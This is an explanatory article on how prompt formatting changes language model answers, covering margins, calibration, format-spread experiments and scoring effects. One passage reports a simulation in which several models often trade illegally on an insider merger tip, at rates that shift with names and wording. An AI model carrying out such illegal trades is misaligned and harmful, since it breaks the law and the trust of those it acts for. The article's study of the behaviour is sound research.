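# Prompt-format noise in language model answers and whether statistics can correct it

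## Formatting changes, answer probabilities and what a correction would have to do

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Part of the prompt carries the task, such as a question, a passage to read and the answers on offer. The rest is the prompt format, which consists of the separators, spaces, capital letters, option labels and field names such as "Question" that arrange the task on the page. People barely notice the format, but language models often respond to it. Format noise is the change in a model's answers, or in the probabilities behind them, when the format changes but the meaning stays the same.

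Here is a question in one format:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A: mercury
B: copper
Answer:
```

And here it is in another:

```
QUESTION - Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
(I) mercury
(II) copper
ANSWER -
```

The reformatted question has field names in capitals, dashes instead of colons, and options labeled with Roman numerals in brackets instead of letters. The question about mercury is otherwise the same, so a model's choice between the two metals should not change. Yet in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found differences of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy between formats that differed only in such details.

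To settle which formatting details are irrelevant, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats and defines which ones are equivalent. Equivalent formats have the same fields, in the same arrangement, under the same field names. Separators, spaces, casing and the style of option numbering may vary. "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but not "Text", because a synonym might slightly change the meaning. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. The team also held constant the worked examples in each prompt, and their order, since both can change answers independently of formatting.

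Other researchers define "format" differently. The four formats in *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) range from small layout changes to quite different arrangements of the same multiple-choice question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) includes a description of the task in the format, and some of its variants rename the answers. Because an answer's name carries meaning, results from this broader set of changes are weaker evidence about punctuation than the word "format" suggests.

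Even a careful paraphrase can change what a question asks, whereas a new separator should not. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions, then used a model acting as judge and a separate entailment classifier to discard rewrites that had changed the meaning. When human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs for whether both versions asked exactly the same thing, agreement was high, at 92 to 98 per cent depending on the dataset. If a model changes its answer on one of the doubtful pairs, though, that may be a reasonable response to a difference in meaning.

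### From text to a margin

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of a single space, shows that Llama 3.1 has one token for the letter D and another for D with a space in front of it. Two prompts that look equivalent to a person are therefore different inputs to the model, and only training can have taught it to treat them alike. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) demonstrates that a space at the end of a prompt can change the most likely continuation. Chat models avoid this problem, according to *SuperBPE* (2025), because special tokens separate the user's text from the reply. Changes elsewhere in the prompt can still affect them.

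For the next position in the text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), *The Token Not Taken*, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of about 3.15 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is 1.15. Subtracting the logits, 2.5 − 1.35, gives the same number because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Log-odds can therefore also be calculated from log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces return instead of logits. *Moral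 Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this cancellation, but notes that OpenAI's interfaces return only the twenty most likely tokens, so an answer further down the list has no visible probability.

The log-odds between two candidate answers is the quantity that matters most in what follows, and its name is the margin:

m(x) = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

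Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, use the margin for yes-or-no questions about images, with y⁺ as "yes" and y⁻ as "no". Its sign shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly. A margin of 0 is a tie, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1. With more than two options, each pair has a margin, and the preferred answer beats all the others. If an answer is several tokens long, its log-probability is the sum over its tokens, which penalises long answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore normalises the scores for length.

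A flip is a change in the model's preferred answer to a question after an irrelevant change to the prompt, which means that the margin has changed sign. A disturbance of half a unit cannot flip a question with a margin of 3 but can easily flip one with a margin of 0.2, and Wang and colleagues found that flips were concentrated among questions with small margins. A prompt change can also affect the model without causing a flip. In a case study in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), changing "Answer" to "ANSWER" did not change the model's correct reply, but many of the measured interactions between parts of the input changed in sign or size.

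### Reading off the answer

Under probability ranking, the evaluator looks up the probability of each listed answer and takes the highest, even if the model would have written a different one. Under greedy decoding, the model writes an answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and a scoring program then searches the text for a valid option. The choice of method often depends on how much access the evaluator has to the model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks probabilities for models with public weights and uses written answers for closed ones. The choice also depends on convention. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ranking is more common for models that have only been pretrained, and matching the written answer is standard for models trained to follow instructions.

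The two methods can give different results for the same model and prompt. Ranking always yields a valid option, but a written answer may contain none, and the scorer then usually marks it wrong. A format can therefore lower a score without changing which option the model gives the highest probability. Ranking can also mislead, because the first token of a reply may be "The" or "I", and the probabilities of the option letters at that point may have little to do with the eventual answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that evaluation by first-token probabilities "heavily misrepresents" the written answers of instruction-tuned models and is more sensitive to format than evaluation of the written answers.

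Greedy decoding involves no random draw, though small numerical differences on shared servers can still alter the probabilities. Many systems sample their tokens instead, so the same prompt can yield different answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran one prompt ten times on each of three models with the randomness set low. On one survey measure, Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement coefficient with a maximum of 1) was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. Anyone who compared two formats by running each once would mistake some of this run-to-run variation for format noise.

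### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two senses in this literature, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish in a footnote. They use it to mean finding a bias and removing it, as one would with a scale that reads 200 grams when empty. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by giving the model a dummy question such as "N/A". Calibration without a qualifier has this meaning throughout.

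Confidence calibration is the other sense, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Mind the Gap* computes by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m and N is the number of answers in all. A model that gave 50 per cent to each side of every yes-or-no question, and was right half the time, would score a perfect zero and be useless. Multiplying every margin by ten, on the other hand, flips no answer and introduces no bias toward "yes" or "no", but it can wreck the confidence calibration. Success in one sense is thus no evidence of success in the other.

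### Splitting a format's effect in two

Suppose m(x) is the margin of question x in some reference format, and m_f(x) its margin in another format f. One can always write

m_f(x) = a_f · m(x) + b_f + e_f(x)

The number a_f scales all the margins, and b_f shifts them all by the same amount. Together they make up the shared shift, the part of the format's effect that follows one rule for every question in the task. The remainder, e_f(x), is the question-specific residual. For this to work, the margin must be taken in the same direction for every question, such as "yes" minus "no" or A minus B. If it were the right answer minus the wrong one, a constant bias toward A would raise the margin where A is right and lower it where B is right, so a simple bias would look like noise.

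Measurements give some support to both parts. Zhao and colleagues show a sentiment prompt that made GPT-3 output "Positive" far too often. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50 to 68 per cent gave 94 per cent accuracy. A cut-off of 68 per cent is a log-odds of 0.75, so the prompt acted much as if it had added a constant of about 0.75 to the log-odds of "Positive". Wang and colleagues fitted the straight-line part of the equation to the effect of irrelevant passages, not formats, and found that it often fits well. The evidence for the residual comes from *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), which attributes 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the prompt template and the example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. Those templates differ in wording as well as layout, so the 54 per cent figure does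 not carry over to changes in format alone.

The equation holds for any data, because e_f(x) is defined as the amount left over, and the split depends on how a_f and b_f are fitted and on which questions are used. The reference format is also an arbitrary choice. If it has an unusual effect on one question, that effect appears in the residual of every other format. No format is obviously the neutral one. When Sclar and colleagues compared how pairs of formats ranked in two models, only 56 to 61 per cent of the pairs kept their order, where chance would give 50.

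An invented example with four yes-or-no questions shows why the split matters. Suppose a_f is 1 and b_f is −0.8, so the new format pulls every answer toward "no".

| Question | Reference margin | With shift of −0.8 | Residual | With shift and residual | After adding 0.8 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
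| 4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

With the shift alone, questions 2 and 3 flip from "yes" to "no". Subtracting the shift, which here means adding 0.8 to every margin, restores all four answers exactly. With the residuals included, the same two questions flip, but the same correction repairs only question 2. Question 3 stays at "no", and question 4, which had kept its original answer, flips to "yes", so two answers are still flipped after the correction.

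Adding a better constant, such as 0.5, would leave only question 3 wrong. But no constant corrects all four answers, because correcting question 3 takes more than 1.1 and question 4 stays correct only if the constant is below 0.7. Stretching the margins does not help either. Question 3 has a higher margin toward "yes" than question 4 in the reference format but a lower one in the new format, so any rule that uses only the margin and preserves order must get one of them wrong. A correction would need information about the individual question, such as its margins in several other formats.

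### What a correction is for

So far, repairing a format has meant restoring the reference answers, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct answers to the four questions are yes, no, yes, no. The reference format gets three right and misses question 2. The format with the constant shift also gets three right, because it flips two answers, which corrects question 2 but makes question 3 wrong. Removing the shift makes the formats agree perfectly but doesn't improve accuracy.

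Real models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models medical questions in five styles, including rewording and role-play. Gemma 2 was the most consistent but had the lowest accuracy of the instruction-tuned models. On 77 of 200 questions from one exam, it gave the same wrong answer in every style. This pattern may be partly specific to weak models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), consistency across paraphrases correlated negatively with accuracy among smaller models (−0.51) and positively among larger ones (0.79). Agreement is therefore some evidence that a strong model is right, but a correction that forces agreement may break that link.

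A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while its answers change. In the paraphrase experiments of Faghih and colleagues, average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 per cent, even though up to 23 per cent of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that repeats one mistake from a model that makes a new mistake in each format, an objection that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes from earlier work by Chatterjee and colleagues.

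Someone who runs a benchmark wants scores that are comparable across laboratories and a ranking that does not depend on trivial formatting choices. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the character between the worked examples. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over many formats. This shows how much the score depends on format, but it does not help a person with one medical question, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

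Two aims can conflict even when both are judged by correctness. When a language model stands in for survey respondents, one researcher may want it to match each person's answer, while another may want it to reproduce the overall distribution of answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* found that prompt changes that improved the match to individual answers could make the overall distribution less accurate.

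## Experiments that vary the format and measure accuracy

The most direct way to measure format noise is to ask a model the same questions in many equivalent formats and compare its accuracy in each. Sclar and colleagues did this in 2023 using a search tool they called FormatSpread. They reported the spread, which is a model's highest accuracy on a task across formats minus its lowest. The models they tested are now old, but later researchers still start from their numbers.

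The program creates a new format from the grammar by picking separators, spaces, casing and numbering from fixed lists, which include four kinds of casing and six numbering styles. Extra rules exclude layouts that hardly anyone would write, such as one with a line break after every field name but no line breaks between fields.

The team used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were other kinds of classification. The team tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, mostly with one or five worked examples in the prompt.

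Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls per task. FormatSpread avoids most of these calls by treating the search as a bandit problem, which means using the results so far to choose which format to test next. Each test scores one format on a small batch of new questions. For every format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. To find the best format, it draws a random value from every distribution in each round, tests the format with the highest draw and updates that format's distribution. It therefore runs more tests on formats that have scored well or have been tested little. It uses half of its calls to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 calls, the result was within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same calls equally among the formats was off by up to 4 points.

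### How large the spreads were

With only ten random formats per task, the median accuracy spread was 7.5 percentage points. One task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The often-quoted maximum of 76 points comes from LLaMA-2-13B.

The spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats can only grow as more formats are tried. Going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. When the team searched 320 formats with a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, the median spread was 17.1 points and the largest was 87.6. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tried, and it doesn't show how much accuracy typically varies between formats. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on a typical task was about 4 points.

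Sampling error inflates spreads too. Suppose ten formats had the same true accuracy, near 50 per cent, and each was tested on its own random sample of 1,000 questions. The best would still beat the worst by about 5 points on average. Sclar and colleagues gave every format the same questions, which reduces this error. If one answer in ten switched between right and wrong when the format changed, chance would produce a spread of about 2 points. Most of the 7.5-point median spread is therefore probably real, but a spread of 2 or 3 points on a test of this size would be weak evidence that the formats differ in accuracy.

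The format also affected which model scored higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so someone who had tested only one of the two formats would have had a significant result and no reason to doubt it.

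### Whether a format's accuracy can be predicted

Sclar and colleagues looked for rules about which formats work better. For each of 31 tasks, they took LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on 500 random formats and grouped the formats by one feature at a time. They called two groups weakly different if the middle halves of their accuracies did not overlap, and strongly different if their full ranges, excluding outliers, did not overlap. The separator after a field name made a strong difference on 22 per cent of tasks, and the numbering style on 10 per cent. Neither casing nor the brackets around an item's number made a strong difference on any task.

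Casing can still matter in a particular format. On one task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent. The effect of casing apparently depends on the rest of the format, so it averages out when one compares all upper-case formats with all lower-case ones.

The team also sampled 30 single-feature changes on each of the 53 tasks. Under probability ranking, 11 per cent of these changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. Under prefix matching, which checks whether the model's written reply begins with the right answer, 24 per cent did, partly because some formats lead the model to write something that is not a valid answer.

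The most extreme example is a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Under probability ranking, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. In the paper's examples for prefix matching, the version with colons did better on the same task, by 61.2 to 33.2 per cent. The 4.3 per cent is far below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four labels. A model that gave almost every passage the same rare label would score about that badly. Calibration could remove this error because it would be a shared shift. Accuracy alone cannot confirm that this happened, because it doesn't show which wrong answers the model chose.

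Sclar and colleagues then tested whether accuracy changes smoothly as a format changes step by step. They built chains of three formats, each one feature away from the last, and counted the monotonic chains, in which accuracy rose twice or fell twice. If the three accuracies were in random order, 33.3 per cent of chains would be monotonic, because two of the six possible orders are. Across 300 chains on each of 24 tasks, the share was 32.4 per cent for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 per cent for the others. The team concluded that improving a format by small steps is unlikely to work well.

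With 3,900 and 3,300 chains, the counting error on each figure is about 0.8 points, so neither is clearly different from one third. What one third means is less obvious. It's the expected figure if every format's accuracy is an independent draw, but also if formats have no effect and the three scores differ only by sampling error. Suppose instead that effects simply add up, so that swapping a colon for a dash is worth the same few points whatever the rest of the format looks like. The second change is then as likely to continue in the direction of the first as to reverse it, and 50 per cent of chains would be monotonic. (Chains that change the same feature twice are an exception and would stay near one third.)

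Each accuracy in this test came from 250 questions. Near 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of such a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or 3.2 points. An error in the middle score of a chain affects both steps, in opposite directions. If the middle format gets lucky, the first step looks too high and the second too low, and the chain looks like a peak. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects of single changes and σ the sampling error of one score. The correlation between the two measured steps is then

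ρ = −σ² / (s² + 2σ²)

and, if effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the share of monotonic chains is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

If changes in accuracy follow a bell curve and 24 per cent of them are 5 points or more, their standard deviation is 4.3 points, which can serve as a rough value of s. With σ at 3.2, the expected share falls from 50 to 42 per cent. That figure is too low if all formats are tested on the same questions, because then only the questions whose result changes between formats add noise. If one question in ten changes, σ is effectively 1.4 and the share is 47 per cent. On these assumptions, sampling error alone would account for between a sixth and a half of the gap between 50 per cent and one third.

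Real effects are probably less evenly spread than a bell curve, with a few large ones and many near zero. In the extreme case, 24 per cent of changes have large effects and the rest have none. The direction of every step without an effect is then random, and the expected share is 40 per cent. Ties lower the share further because the test counts only strict rises and falls. Two equally good formats would get the same score on 250 questions about 8 per cent of the time.

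| Assumption | Monotonic chains |
|---|---|
| Effects add up, no sampling error | 50% |
| Bell-curve effects, same 250 questions, one result in ten changes | 47% |
| Bell-curve effects, separate samples of 250 questions | 42% |
| Only 24% of changes have any effect | 40% |
| Only 24% of changes have any effect, ties counted | 35% |
| Every accuracy an independent draw, no ties | 33.3% |
| Measured | 32.4% and 33.6% |

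The measurement is evidence against the hypothesis that most small format changes affect accuracy and that their effects add up. It can barely distinguish between accuracy varying chaotically across formats and a few influential features having additive effects while the others have none. The second explanation is a real possibility because separators have large effects on some tasks.

Unpredictability in this sense doesn't prevent calibration. Even if a format's shared shift can't be guessed from its punctuation, it may be easy to measure by running the format on some inputs and looking at the answers.

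### The character between the examples

Sclar and colleagues always put a line break between the worked examples in a prompt. Su and colleagues replaced it with each of 29 punctuation marks and symbols and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Accuracy varied by 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it varied by 45.6 points, from 33.0 per cent with a question mark to 78.6 with an at sign. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities the team needed, so they scored GPT-4o's written answers with a text-matching rule, and some of the lost accuracy may come from answers the rule could not parse.

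One or two characters with unusual results account for much of this spread. Without the question mark and the colon, GPT-4o's spread falls to 17.6 points. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was 16.4 points, but 29 of the 30 characters gave accuracies between 79.0 and 81.4 per cent, and only the question mark gave a much lower one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma scored 69.7 per cent with the line break and between 59.2 and 61.8 per cent with every other character.

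The design also makes the prompts harder to process. When a question mark replaces the line break, one example runs straight into the next, which would slow a human reader too. The published instructions for reproducing the results also remove the usual space before each answer, in every condition. Llama 3.1 8B never got above 52.0 per cent on MMLU in this experiment, whereas Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, got 62.8 per cent from the same model without worked examples. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Su and colleagues probably measured the effect of separators on models whose accuracy the prompt had already lowered.

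They also tried telling the model which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy, for example from 52.2 to 77.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, but it did not reliably reduce the spread in accuracy across characters. On that test, the spread fell from 40.0 to 17.9 points for the 70B model. It rose from 29.1 to 46.4 points for the 8B model, because accuracy improved a great deal with most characters but hardly at all with the underscore.

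### Changes of wording

Kostić and colleagues changed the wording of the questions rather than their layout. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite three benchmarks, either by replacing words with synonyms or by changing sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. They then tested 23 models on the originals and the rewrites. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.64.

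The larger number probably arises in part because some rewrites damaged the questions. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of a psychological theory, becomes "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might well hesitate over that wording, so a model's error there is not necessarily noise. Rearranging a sentence leaves technical terms intact, so 1.64 points is the better estimate of how much a harmless rewrite changes average accuracy.

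Each drop compares the average accuracy on one original with that on one rewrite, so it is also a different quantity from a spread. A change that lowers every model's score by a similar amount has little effect on their ranking. On MMLU the ranking barely changed, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical orders) of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. It changed more on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.93.

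### Choices instead of scores

Accuracy can only be measured on questions with a right answer, but format noise can also affect what a model decides to do. In one simulation, a model manages a stock portfolio for a struggling firm and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. It can trade illegally on the tip or refrain. The simulation ran seven models on the original text and 36 variants of it, 300 times each. The variants changed names, punctuation, layout or wording, and some rewrote the whole scenario.

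GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade in every version. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often traded illegally. Both formatting and wording significantly changed how often they did so, and wording had the larger effect. For three of these models, the lowest rate of illegal trades across versions was zero and the highest was between 70 and 88 per cent. Llama traded illegally in 43 per cent of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88 per cent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, the standard error of such a rate is at most 2.9 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

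A company's name is content, not format, even if it ought to be irrelevant here. Some of the rewrites also changed relevant details. For example, a "reliable source" became a contact, and a cautious trader could reasonably treat the two differently. The formatting variants better isolate the effect of format, and their effects were smaller but still significant in all four models.

The other three models may have been steady because they strongly favoured refusing, which can hide a good deal of format noise. With zero illegal trades in 300 runs, a model's rate is probably below 1 per cent, but the same model might be less steady on a decision it found difficult.

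### Larger and newer models

Accuracy near the maximum hides format effects in a similar way. A model that scores 97 per cent with its worst format cannot have a spread of more than 3 points. Spreads should therefore shrink as models improve on a fixed test, even if the models don't become less sensitive to format.

Even so, size alone has not reliably reduced spreads. Su and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 with their 30 separators. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on multiple-choice questions about images. It combined four sets of option labels, four punctuation marks after the label and three separators between options into 48 formats, and averaged out the effect of option order. The last three rows of this table come from its results on V*Bench, a test of finding details in high-resolution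 images.

| Test | Smaller model | Spread | Larger model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.0 |
| V*Bench | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.7 |
| V*Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 | Gemma 3 27B | 5.9 |
| V*Bench | GPT-5.2 nano | 4.2 | GPT-5.2 mini | 4.2 |

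The larger model's accuracy varied less across formats in three of the six comparisons and more in two. On another dataset in the same study, switching between two formats moved the older model LLaVA-OV from second-last to first among seven models and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points, far more than the accuracy of the GPT-5.2 models changed.

In Kostić and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, size made little difference to how much accuracy models lost to synonyms, among models that could do the test. Qwen3 lost 9.7 points with 4 billion parameters and 9.4 with 235 billion. Across the whole sample, they report that larger models lost more, with a correlation of 0.84 between the size of the drop and the logarithm of model size. But the smallest models scored no better than guessing on the original questions, so their accuracy could hardly fall. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to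 lose less.

Training seems to help more than size, although the evidence is mixed. Using prefix matching to score answers, Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 over 320 formats, compared with 12 to 28 points for their other models over just ten formats. Yet instruction tuning did not remove the spread of Falcon-7B. Su and colleagues found that a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters varied by 1.2 points on MMLU across all 30 separators after ordinary instruction tuning. They give no figures for the model before this training, so the small spread may have other causes. Varying the separators during training did not reduce the spread, which was 2.2 points. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and found that instruction tuning, larger size and worked examples were all associated with lower sensitivity,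 but it measured interactions inside the models, not accuracy.

Reviews reach a similar view. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that instruction-tuned models depend less on carefully made examples but can still respond to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

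Reasoning step by step before answering does not guarantee stability either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions and found that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average in its reasoning mode, the largest drop among the leading models tested. However, typing errors damage the words themselves, and each score came from only 100 questions. In contrast, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting context to school mathematics problems and found that GPT-4o-mini collapsed but the reasoning model o4-mini did not.

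Small tests can also make a recent model look sensitive or insensitive to format by chance. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on electricity grid calculations in four prompt formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5 per cent of the right value in 37 to 38 per cent of cases in every format, and the paper calls it insensitive to format, but its average error ranged from 0.515 to 0.812 across formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format on 50 test cases was not its best on 100 new ones. The formats also asked for different kinds of output, so even a stable difference between them would not be due to layout alone.

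The same problem affects a result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models reason about people's preferences, Astra's accuracy rose from 86.2 to 99.2 per cent when it received the requirements as explicit JSON, a structured data format, instead of in their original form. Claude 5 Sonnet's rose from 86.9 to 93.4 per cent. Nearly all of Astra's gain came from tasks about preferences, where its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 98.9 per cent. On tasks about fixed constraints, it was already at 100 per cent. This pattern suggests that the JSON version specified something about the preferences that the original left open. If so, Astra improved because the question was clearer, and the 13-point gain is weak evidence of how a change of punctuation alone would affect its accuracy.

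## Experiments that keep the answers and change the scoring

An accuracy figure depends on the scoring program as well as on the model, because a correct reply that the program cannot parse counts as wrong. The experiments in the previous section mostly combine these scoring errors and changes in the model's answers in one number.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried to separate the two by scoring the same models in two ways. They tested four models with public weights and three commercial models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. Their multiple-choice templates differ in wording, option labels and requested reply format.

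The rigid scoring ranked the answer options by probability on three multiple-choice tests, measured word overlap with the correct answer on NarrativeQA (questions about stories), and automatically extracted the final answer on MATH (competition problems). The alternative used a second language model as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. The main judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

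On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under probability ranking ran from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Newer training doesn't explain the improvement, because the judge also reduced the standard deviation for the much older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14 points to 1.8.

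These multiple-choice results don't quite keep the answers fixed, since the highest-ranked option may not be the one the model writes. The free-form tests are a better comparison because both scorers are applied to the same text. On NarrativeQA, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 with word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference is "50 years", to 0.87 with a language model as scorer. On MATH it was 0.96 with either scorer. The MATH scoring program simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, so a scorer can be stable without being a language model.

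The judge helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the four open models, the rank correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. It was 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the commercial models scored well above the open ones and rarely changed places with them.

### What the human markers found

To check the judge, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was only 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so Gemma 2, the model checked there, was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half of the questions. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter.

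The share of questions with identical results can only fall as one adds templates. How often two randomly chosen templates disagree about a question is easier to interpret, and it follows from the published Fleiss' kappa (κ, agreement corrected for chance) and the share of correct answers, p:

disagreement = (1 − κ) · 2p(1 − p)

For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77 and accuracy p is about 0.90, so two templates disagree on roughly 4 per cent of questions. On GPQA Diamond, κ is 0.67, so they disagree on 14 to 16 per cent if accuracy is between 30 and 70 per cent.

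Even the 4 per cent disagreement is enough to account for the variation that remained on ARC-Challenge. If two templates disagree on 4 per cent of the test set's roughly 1,170 questions, and each is equally likely to be the one that gets such a question right, chance alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of about 0.004, close to the measured 0.005. The stable average is therefore what we would expect if no template were better than another but each changed some of the answers.

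### Replies that the scorer cannot read

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured accuracy and parseability, the share of written answers that the scoring program can read, for four models on seven tasks. Each task came in five "wrappers", which required a bare answer, a JSON object, labeled fields, labeled fields between markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. There were 200 questions per task and five sampled replies per question in each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 outputs. The index is the spread in accuracy across wrappers, and its average over the tasks ranged from 0.024 to 0.763 across the models.

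| Model | Mean spread in accuracy | Mean spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's results show how a spread this large can arise. The JSON wrapper specified a single object and no Markdown, but 85.3 per cent of Phi-4's replies began with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown. A person could easily find the answer inside, but the scoring program could read only 2.8 per cent of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7 per cent. On the same tasks, Phi-4's accuracy with its best wrapper averaged at least 76 per cent.

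At least 12 per cent of the replies had no code fence and were still unreadable, so fences can't be the whole explanation. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, so a reply that started with reasoning may have ended before reaching an answer.

Across the 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, Mehta fitted a regression of accuracy on parseability, with separate terms for each model, task and wrapper. An increase of 10 points in parseability went with an increase of 8.2 points in accuracy, and parseability accounted for 82 per cent of the variation that the other terms left unexplained. Part of this is built into the scoring rule, because

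accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies

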